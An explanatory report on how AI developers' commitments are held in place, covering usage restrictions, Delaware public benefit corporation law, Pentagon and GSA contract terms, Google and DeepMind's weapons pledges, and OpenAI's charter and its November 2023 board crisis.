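# Contracts, Charters and Culture: What Keeps AI Developers to Their Stated Values

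## How a company's values can be written down, and who can enforce them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often state limits on how anyone may use them. A developer may say that its models will not run weapons that kill without human control, or that it will not help a government spy on its population. Some developers write such limits into contracts or the legal documents that set up the company. Others publish them as principles, or rely on leaders and staff who hold the same views. Governments, investors and customers have put pressure on all of these arrangements, and people who follow the industry disagree about which ones can withstand it.

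Suppose a developer announces that nobody may use its language model for mass surveillance. A government agency that already pays for the model, and could become its largest customer, asks the developer to drop the limit, arguing that the surveillance it has in mind is legal. If the limit is in a signed contract, the agency cannot remove it alone. If the limit is a paragraph on the developer's website, the chief executive can delete it the same day. If the developer never wrote it down, much depends on whether its engineers would accept the change. A roughly similar dispute broke out in early 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) could use its Claude models.

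### Five forms a promise can take

The surveillance limit could be a usage restriction, a contract term that forbids a customer to use a product for named purposes. It could follow from the company's charter, the document filed with a state that creates the company and sets its legal purpose. (OpenAI's published "Charter", despite the name, is a statement of principles.) It could depend on corporate structure, the arrangement of ownership and board seats that determines who controls the company. It could be a voluntary policy, a published rule that the company can change on its own. Or it could be part of the organisational culture, what leaders and staff expect the company to do and not do, which is backed by reputation, protest and resignation but not by law.

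| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it, and how fast | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The party it protects; for a usage restriction, the developer | Both parties, as fast as they can agree | Damages, or the end of the contract |
| Charter or legal purpose | Shareholders; for a nonprofit, usually a state attorney general | The board and shareholders, typically over weeks or months | Usually a court order, seldom money |
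| Corporate structure | Whoever holds the votes or board seats | Holders of those rights, often after months of bargaining with investors | Executives can lose their jobs |
| Voluntary policy | Usually nobody outside; a regulator where a statute applies | Management, in a day | Bad press; fines where a statute applies |
| Organisational culture | Staff, recruits and the public, informally | Nobody by decree; leaders shift it over months or years by hiring and firing | Resignations, protest, harder recruiting |

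A binding commitment is a promise that someone other than the company's current leaders can enforce. In a usage restriction, the customer makes the promise and the developer holds the right to enforce it, so the developer can also waive it. The people whom an agency might put under surveillance are not parties to the contract and normally cannot sue to enforce it. A usage restriction therefore binds the customer much more firmly than the developer. It binds the developer as well only if someone else, such as an investor with a veto, has a right to object.

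A company's corporate structure can help enforce its values by determining who makes decisions. A trust or a nonprofit might hold the shares that elect the directors, who can block a deal they dislike or dismiss the chief executive who wants it. They can do this without a judge having to interpret the word "surveillance". But they have to hear about the deal in time and be willing to act against the executives who give them most of their information.

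Voluntary policies were once almost entirely outside the law, but that has begun to change. As Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. A large developer violates the statute if it fails to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The statute concerns catastrophic risks, so it would mostly not cover a pledge about surveillance.

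Nobody can sue over a breach of culture, but staff can refuse work, talk to reporters or leave. This hurts companies most where they compete for a small pool of researchers. Google employees made that argument in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter, quoted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, saying the plan would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

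### Public benefit corporations in Delaware

Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created this type of for-profit company in 2013. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter.

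Directors have great freedom in striking that balance. A decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit, so the targets of a surveillance programme would have no claim under the statute. At least once every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how well it has promoted the benefit, measured against objectives and standards that the board chooses. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. It also need not obtain outside certification, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) notes.

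Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is a $2 billion stake, which few besides founders, investment funds and corporate partners are likely to hold. If the same company listed its shares at that value, plaintiffs would need only $2 million worth, or 0.002% of the total. A public offering would therefore let many more shareholders sue to defend the company's mission, though people usually discuss it as a threat to that mission.

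They could win only limited remedies there. According to Practical Law (2020), they could complain that the directors have stopped pursuing one of the interests they must balance, or have made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest, the plaintiff could seek only an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop), not damages. An injunction that blocked a contract would matter a great deal. But a board that dropped its surveillance limit could answer that the revenue serves shareholders and that national security serves the public, and a judge seems unlikely to find that no rational person could agree.

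Such suits have been very rare. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first addressed the duties of directors of public benefit corporations on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The form was then thirteen years old. The case, which did not involve AI, concerned a financing deal that gave two of MPower Financing's largest lenders control of the company. The plaintiffs alleged that the committee that evaluated the deal had breached its duties. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that they failed to plead enough facts to overcome the directors' statutory protection.

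The court also held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise shareholder value when they approve a change of control (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). Directors of an ordinary company generally must do so. The ruling helps a board that wants to protect its mission from a high bidder, but it doesn't help a shareholder when the board itself has lost interest in the mission.

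Changing a company's purpose is not especially hard. Under general Delaware law, the board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the shares approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly gave shareholders appraisal rights on certain amendments, so they could have a court value their shares and the company pay them out. The current statute no longer contains that provision.

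### How the US government buys AI, and how it stops

Government customers have put some of the hardest pressure on developers' limits. Unlike a private company, the US government makes its ordinary purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses. Even so, restrictions on government use are routine, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. When an agency buys AI as a commercial product, it starts from the supplier's standard terms, including the acceptable use policy. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return. Agencies that order through a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, generally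 inherit that agreement's limits. A slower procedure lets agencies negotiate nearly everything afresh, but they tend to avoid it for AI.

A developer can often get a limit into a federal contract simply by selling on its usual terms, but it may still lose the customer. Standard clauses let the government end a contract for its own convenience, without alleging that the supplier did anything wrong. The government pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the remainder. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a federal court read the government's right to terminate into an Army housing contract that had left it out. Judges rarely overturn such a termination unless the supplier proves bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. An agency that dislikes a usage restriction can therefore end the contract instead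 of breaking the restriction, and the developer's commitment then costs it whatever the rest of the contract was worth.

The developer has no matching right to walk away. As Trope sets out, a federal statute allows agencies to make a contractor keep working while a dispute is pending, and the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance". Private contracts seldom contain such a duty. A developer that caught an agency breaking its surveillance limit would file a claim with the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, and would keep supplying the model until the claim and any appeals were resolved. Stopping work would probably put the developer in breach, and would damage the past-performance record that officials consult before awarding new contracts.

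There is a narrow exception if the government's own breach is serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. The contractor may then treat the contract as over, and long non-payment is the usual example. This is risky, because a court that later judges the breach to be minor will hold the contractor in default. Most suppliers can realistically refuse only when the contract comes up for renewal. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel Project Maven, even under pressure from its staff. Google instead declined to seek the follow-on work.

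Much military AI work is done under agreements called "other transactions", which are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The two sides negotiate the terms, so a developer might have the right to switch off its model on the day of a breach, or no such right at all. An article in Lawfare argues that the type of agreement becomes decisive once the relationship turns hostile. Outsiders who don't know which type a company has signed cannot tell whether its red lines, the uses it says it will never permit, are enforceable in practice.

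### What "any lawful use" means

An all-lawful-uses clause, also worded "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a product for anything the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause Pentagon policy in the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memo dated 9 January. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July) and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

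Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) took this to rule out any usage limits beyond those in statute, though in February the Pentagon had not yet released the clause's wording. In practice, according to Defense One (2026), a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

In the surveillance example, the clause replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with the law's. This matters wherever the law is unsettled or looser than the developer would like. It also matters who interprets the law, because the agency's own lawyers judge first whether a programme is legal, sometimes in secret, and a court may not consider the question for years. If the law later changes, the same contract may permit a use that was illegal when the parties signed, unless they tied the clause to the law as it stood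 on a given date.

Some contracts pair the clause with a list of laws that the government must follow. Tillipman's Washington Technology article distinguishes the scope of such a restriction from its enforceability. Repeating the law in a contract doesn't broaden the restriction's scope, because it forbids nothing new. But an agency that breaks the law also breaks the contract, which gives the developer a remedy. Without that term, the developer generally could not go to court over other people's constitutional rights. This is a gain, though a smaller one than a ban on uses that the law permits.

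Making the clause standard also changes the bargaining. Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the government now has to justify adding oversight, which affects audit rights and testing in every AI purchase. The wording has spread. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that when the Pentagon announced a group of deals for AI in classified settings, it said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use".

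A model may not do work that a contract permits, because developers surround deployed models with a safety stack of trained refusals, filters that detect forbidden uses, and similar technical safeguards. A contract can also limit the safety stack, as the terms that GSA drafted for civilian agencies in March 2026 would have done. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a draft that gave the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose and barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Had those terms survived, a developer could not have relied on a filter to block uses that the contract no longer prohibited.

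Industry objected, and GSA's June draft cut the licence back to the scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. Where it applies, it takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, and suppliers have seven days to report material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a departure from its own regulations ahead of formal rulemaking, so the terms could still change. The clause mostly concerns government data and factual accuracy, and it is unclear how often a ban on surveillance would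 conflict with it. Still, such a ban is less secure in a supplier's standard terms of service than it was a year earlier.

### Whether a promise survives, and whether anyone keeps it

People who argue about these mechanisms often confuse whether a commitment survives pressure to change it with whether people obey it while it is in force.

A company might follow a voluntary policy to the letter for years and then delete it. Neither side can strike out a contract term alone, but the term can be hard to enforce. The agency may run the model on a classified network where the developer sees little of what users ask for, and a limit can't be enforced if nobody can check whether users follow it. The safety stack helps enforce limits, since a filter blocks a request whether or not the user has read the contract. It does very little to keep those limits in place, because the developer can usually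 retune the filter whenever it likes.

When a commitment is dropped, there is normally a new document or a vote to show it, but disobeying a commitment that is still in force leaves fewer traces. Outsiders tend to learn of disobedience through leaks or lawsuits, if at all, so the absence of known violations may only mean that no one was in a position to look.

One reason to write values down is that founders sell, boards change, and an executive who believed in a limit may feel differently about it after a bad quarter. A signed term or charter provision remains in place for their successors. Removing it requires another party's consent, or at least a vote, which gives opponents of the change time and a specific proposal to oppose. Written terms also help an executive who wants to refuse a large customer, because "the contract doesn't allow it" is easier to say than "we would rather not".

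Those who put more weight on culture argue that drafters can't foresee every use. A lawyer who banned "mass surveillance" in 2023 had to guess at uses that models could not yet perform. The text may not settle whether the ban covers an agency that buys phone-location records from data brokers and asks a model to sort them, in which case somebody inside the company has to decide. Somebody also has to notice the use and be willing to risk losing a large customer by objecting. Staff who care about the reason for the limit will do this even in cases that no contract mentions, but even a well-drafted clause can go unenforced if they don't care. Economists have tested how far formal terms and trust support or undermine each other.

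## Google's promises on weapons, from the DeepMind purchase to 2025

Google agreed to keep its AI out of weapons when it bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. It published a similar promise as company policy in 2018, after thousands of its staff objected to a Pentagon contract, and deleted that policy in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who had asked for the 2014 promise, was one of the two executives who signed the announcement.

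### The terms of the 2014 sale

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at every kind of intellectual work. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. This let Hassabis ask for unusual terms in the negotiations, which took up much of his 2013.

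According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), one of those terms was a pledge, obtained by Hassabis, that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo told him in an interview that he had signed a contract to that effect, Hassabis did not dispute it. The text has never been made public, so outsiders don't know how it defined a military purpose, how long it was meant to last, or what the founders could do if Google broke it.

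Hodson reported details of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the purchase. Senior London barristers drafted the agreement, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson's account of the agreement doesn't mention weapons, so the military pledge may have been a separate term of the sale.

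Probably no one would have gone to court over either promise. Once the sale closed, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a subsidiary very rarely sues the parent that can replace its directors. The founders might have had a claim if they had signed in their own names, but they would have been suing their employer while much of their payout from the sale still depended on staying. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had pushed the founders' payout dates back by two years. Nobody has reported that staff or any outside body had a right to enforce the terms. The parties could also have agreed to drop them without telling anyone.

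The Ethics Board would have been little help with an ordinary arms sale. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, Suleyman said in 2017 that the board dealt with questions about AGI, then a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Image-recognition software for a drone was presumably outside its remit. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has written that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned the board. In 2019, Hodson's sources were still describing a panel with real legal force. Both accounts may be right, since a board can keep its legal powers for years without meeting.

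### The attempt to become semi-independent

DeepMind's leaders also sought a corporate structure that would not depend on Google's goodwill. Senior managers had been negotiating for years for an independent legal structure for their more sensitive research, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

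Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby, for the book *The Infinity Machine*, that the aim was to secure safety in a "trustless" way, meaning through an arrangement that would hold even if the two sides no longer trusted each other. A semi-independent board would have had a large advantage over the 2014 contract because, if it controlled DeepMind's technology, it could have refused a military sale without anyone having to sue.

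Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, Singh reports.

Money probably explains much of the refusal. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, according to Hodson. It spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million. A parent company that covers such losses for years is unlikely to hand over control just as the technology begins to look valuable. The Journal saw the decision as part of a wider effort by Google and other large technology companies to strengthen their control over AI research.

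DeepMind also had much less bargaining power in 2021 than in 2013, when it could have refused to sell. Google now owned it, and the managers' main threat was that they and their researchers might leave. Founders who want an independent board are therefore far more likely to get one before a sale than after.

An earlier dispute over hospital data had already shown how little DeepMind's assurances constrained its parent. Suleyman ran DeepMind Health, which built an app to warn doctors in British public hospitals when a patient was getting worse. He wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and the hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had set up an independent review panel whose members could speak freely in public, but they had no power to stop the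 move. One of them had already quit, reportedly because he thought the panel was for show.

DeepMind told Hodson, however, that it had not yet moved any of its hospital contracts to Google and would not do so without the hospitals' consent. The hospitals were separate organisations with signed agreements, and Google could not consent on their behalf. No outside party is known to have held a similar right over the weapons pledge.

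In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind its rivals (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The new unit built the Gemini models that Google sells to businesses and governments, which made it difficult to tell which technology the 2014 pledge still covered. Perrigo writes that by 2025 the pledge was "no more" and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis did not tell him when the pledge had ended or whether the founders had formally released Google from it. The pledge may have kept DeepMind's work away from armed forces for some years, but there is no public example of Google turning down a sale because of it.

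### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google made its next promise in response to a staff revolt. In April 2018 employees petitioned Pichai to cancel Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage contract. More than 4,000 eventually signed, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. That was roughly one in twenty of Alphabet's employees, who then numbered about 85,000. Reports differ on how many resigned. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "dozens" left in May, but Gizmodo, which broke the story, had counted about a dozen. The lower figure seems more reliable.

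At the start of June, about two months after the petition, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Staff could not legally force this decision, so it is good evidence that organisational culture can end a government contract. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Employees knew about a specific contract while it was still running, and rivals were eager to hire them. The contract was also small, initially worth about $9 million to Google according to press reports, although some executives hoped it would lead to much more.

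Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June, days after the company confirmed its decision, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. They included seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. In a post quoted by Digital Trends, Pichai called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

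Google's *AI Principles* listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...", surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Under the same list, Google would pursue a technology that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This left the decision to Google's judgement, whereas the weapons ban applied regardless of the benefits.

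The ban was narrower than it appeared. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage may help someone choose a target, but a company lawyer could argue that its principal purpose is to sort video. So the principles might not have prohibited Project Maven itself. Pichai also allowed for other military work, such as search and rescue, training and cybersecurity, according to the AFP report *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

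The principles do seem to have influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google gave up only a fairly small chance of getting the contract. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 Google won a place, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, on a replacement worth up to $9 billion. The weapons ban was still in force, but its wording did not cover general-purpose computing.

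In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its three founders and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, were among more than 5,000 individuals who signed. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

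The pledge covered far fewer weapons than Google's principles did, but Google's management could not repeal it for the signers. It had no enforcement mechanism, and each signer had to decide what counted as support. It was unclear, for example, whether a signer could keep building a general-purpose model that their employer sold to an army.

### What Google removed in 2025

The ban on weapons lasted almost six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post on the company's blog. Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including the specific prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. The new version had three broad themes: "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress" (Google, 2025). Management did not need the agreement of the employees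 whose protest had led to the original list.

Manyika and Hassabis gave mostly geopolitical reasons for the revision. They wrote that "global competition" for AI leadership was taking place in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", as the Jersey Evening Post reported, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". A year later, Google (2026) said the revision reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

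Hassabis defended the change in more detail that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. He argued that the world had changed, because only a few companies could build advanced AI eight or ten years earlier, whereas Chinese, Western and open-source models were now widely available. He also thought that "Western democratic values are under threat", and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks.

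Those examples are a weak argument for removing a ban on weapons. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, and its list of prohibited uses never included defending against a biological attack. The availability of other models doesn't help Hassabis's case much either. If armies can get a good enough model elsewhere, Google's refusal prevents little harm, but it also does little damage to the democracies he wants to protect.

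His geopolitical argument is better. If authoritarian states will build AI weapons whatever Google does, democracies could end up worse armed if one of the few companies with the best models refuses to help. Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that "some countries are building them". Someone could accept all of this and still want Google to keep a narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that matched the pledge Hassabis had signed in 2018, but the announcement did not include one.

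Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. He answered that "Nothing's changed about our principles" and said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He was partly right, since that test was on the 2018 list, but Google had listed its ban on weapons alongside the test so that the ban would not depend on it. After February 2025, Google's committees would weigh up proposals to build weapons, which the ban had previously ruled out.

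### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis gave Mallaby a more general argument against relying on written guarantees. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. He expected a governance board would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch". He thought a safety charter would fail because the people writing it would have to draw bright lines years in advance, before they understood the technology, and would probably draw them in the wrong places.

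After the talks with Google failed, Hassabis decided to put his effort into building "real trust" instead, according to Transformer, an online publication about AI. He reasoned that an executive who had helped the parent company succeed would be included when safety questions came up, and that the other people involved would know him and have reasons to listen. He saw this change of mind as part of growing up, a move from idealism to realism, and he hoped to keep his values as he made it.

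DeepMind's own history gives him a good deal of support. Its founders obtained an ethics board with the help of senior barristers, but nobody has reported any decision the board made. The 2018 weapons ban also dated quickly. Google wrote it before companies sold large language models, and a general-purpose model has no "principal purpose" in the sense Google meant, so the ban might barely have covered the product that armed forces later wanted most. A trusted executive could still have objected to a sale before anyone signed a contract.

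Hassabis also had influence. Hodson found that many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to him than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. Google's internal judgement has also kept it out of at least one weapons project since it dropped the ban. In February 2026 the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

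Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the classified agreement Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026, thinks Hassabis has this backwards. In his account in Transformer, Turner called DeepMind an "important experiment in governance", and he thinks the experiment failed. In his view, a person who takes part in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and also owns company stock, has friends among the colleagues who want the deal, and would like to believe that staying was the right choice.

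Outsiders also learn less from such a person. A board can be required to record its votes or report when management overrules it. If an executive gives way in a private meeting, staff may never learn whether he objected. Turner also points out that Hassabis gave up on formal structures only after Pichai had refused him one. Hassabis never had a working independent board to compare with his place in Google's leadership, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

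His point about badly drawn lines is a strong objection to rules that nobody can change, but a much weaker one to rules that management cannot change alone. DeepMind and Google could have agreed on a ban that they would revise as the technology developed, but only if an outside trustee approved each revision or Google published its reasons several months ahead. The 2018 principles had no such condition.

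Relying on particular people also stops working when they change jobs. In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that he was comfortable with Google's approach partly because it had "the right people actually in senior positions". Eighteen months later he gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the unit and reports to Pichai, told staff that its mission had not changed. Hassabis may well keep some influence as chairman, but he no longer makes the daily decisions.

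Dean left Google at the same time, after 27 years, to start a company called Discovery Loop with several colleagues. He told The New York Times that outside Google they might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor.

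## OpenAI's charter and the nonprofit that was meant to protect it

OpenAI started with the kind of independent board that Hassabis spent years trying to get from Google. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders and with directors who owed their duties to a charitable mission. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had voted against him. The nonprofit nearly lost control of the business altogether in the restructuring that followed, and kept it largely because two state attorneys general had a legal right to intervene.

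### The Charter and the cap on profits

In its Charter, a short set of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Most unusually, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

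A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, but the public could not sue to enforce one stated in a charter on OpenAI's website. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation had more legal force. The Markup (2025) reported that in December 2024 a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI citing clauses under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". A state can enforce such a clause, but the clause is little help in judging whether a particular product or customer serves that purpose.

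By 2019 OpenAI's leaders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors would give. That March they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion, without getting a seat on the board.

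### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote.

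On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft got the news only minutes before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Talks with the board broke down on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

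On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor, who would be chair.

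The directors had legal control of OpenAI, and no court or shareholder had overruled them, but most of the company's value lay in people who could leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed work fairly quickly. The directors could have refused to back down and let the employees leave. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but the same people would probably have carried on the same research at a company with no charitable duty.

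The staff used the same threat that had helped to end Google's work on Project Maven, but they used it against the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Many were loyal to Altman, many stood to make a lot of money from the share sale, and the directors had given them almost no reason to side with the board. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Toner said six months later that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had told the staff this on the first day, fewer might have signed.

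In return for giving way, the directors kept Altman off the board at first and got him to accept an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he regained his seat. The campaign group Public Citizen later told the attorneys general that the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business since at least the crisis.

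### The military ban that OpenAI deleted in 2024

On 10 January 2024, about seven weeks after the deal to bring Altman back, OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the public rules for customers. The old version had prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The new version dropped the broader military ban but still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later.

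OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that a blanket ban had seemed to exclude work it supported, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency. That was a reasonable argument for an exception, but OpenAI removed the whole prohibition. Management could do this without a board vote, a customer's consent or a court's approval. The nonprofit still had every formal power it had held in November, but none of them protected the policy. The Charter didn't prevent the change either, because it did not mention armed forces. OpenAI won its 2025 Pentagon award within eighteen months.

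### How the nonprofit kept control

Changing the corporate structure took much longer. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, investors reportedly objected to nonprofit control after Altman's dismissal. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

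But OpenAI had to deal with two state attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets held in that state, ran his own investigation.

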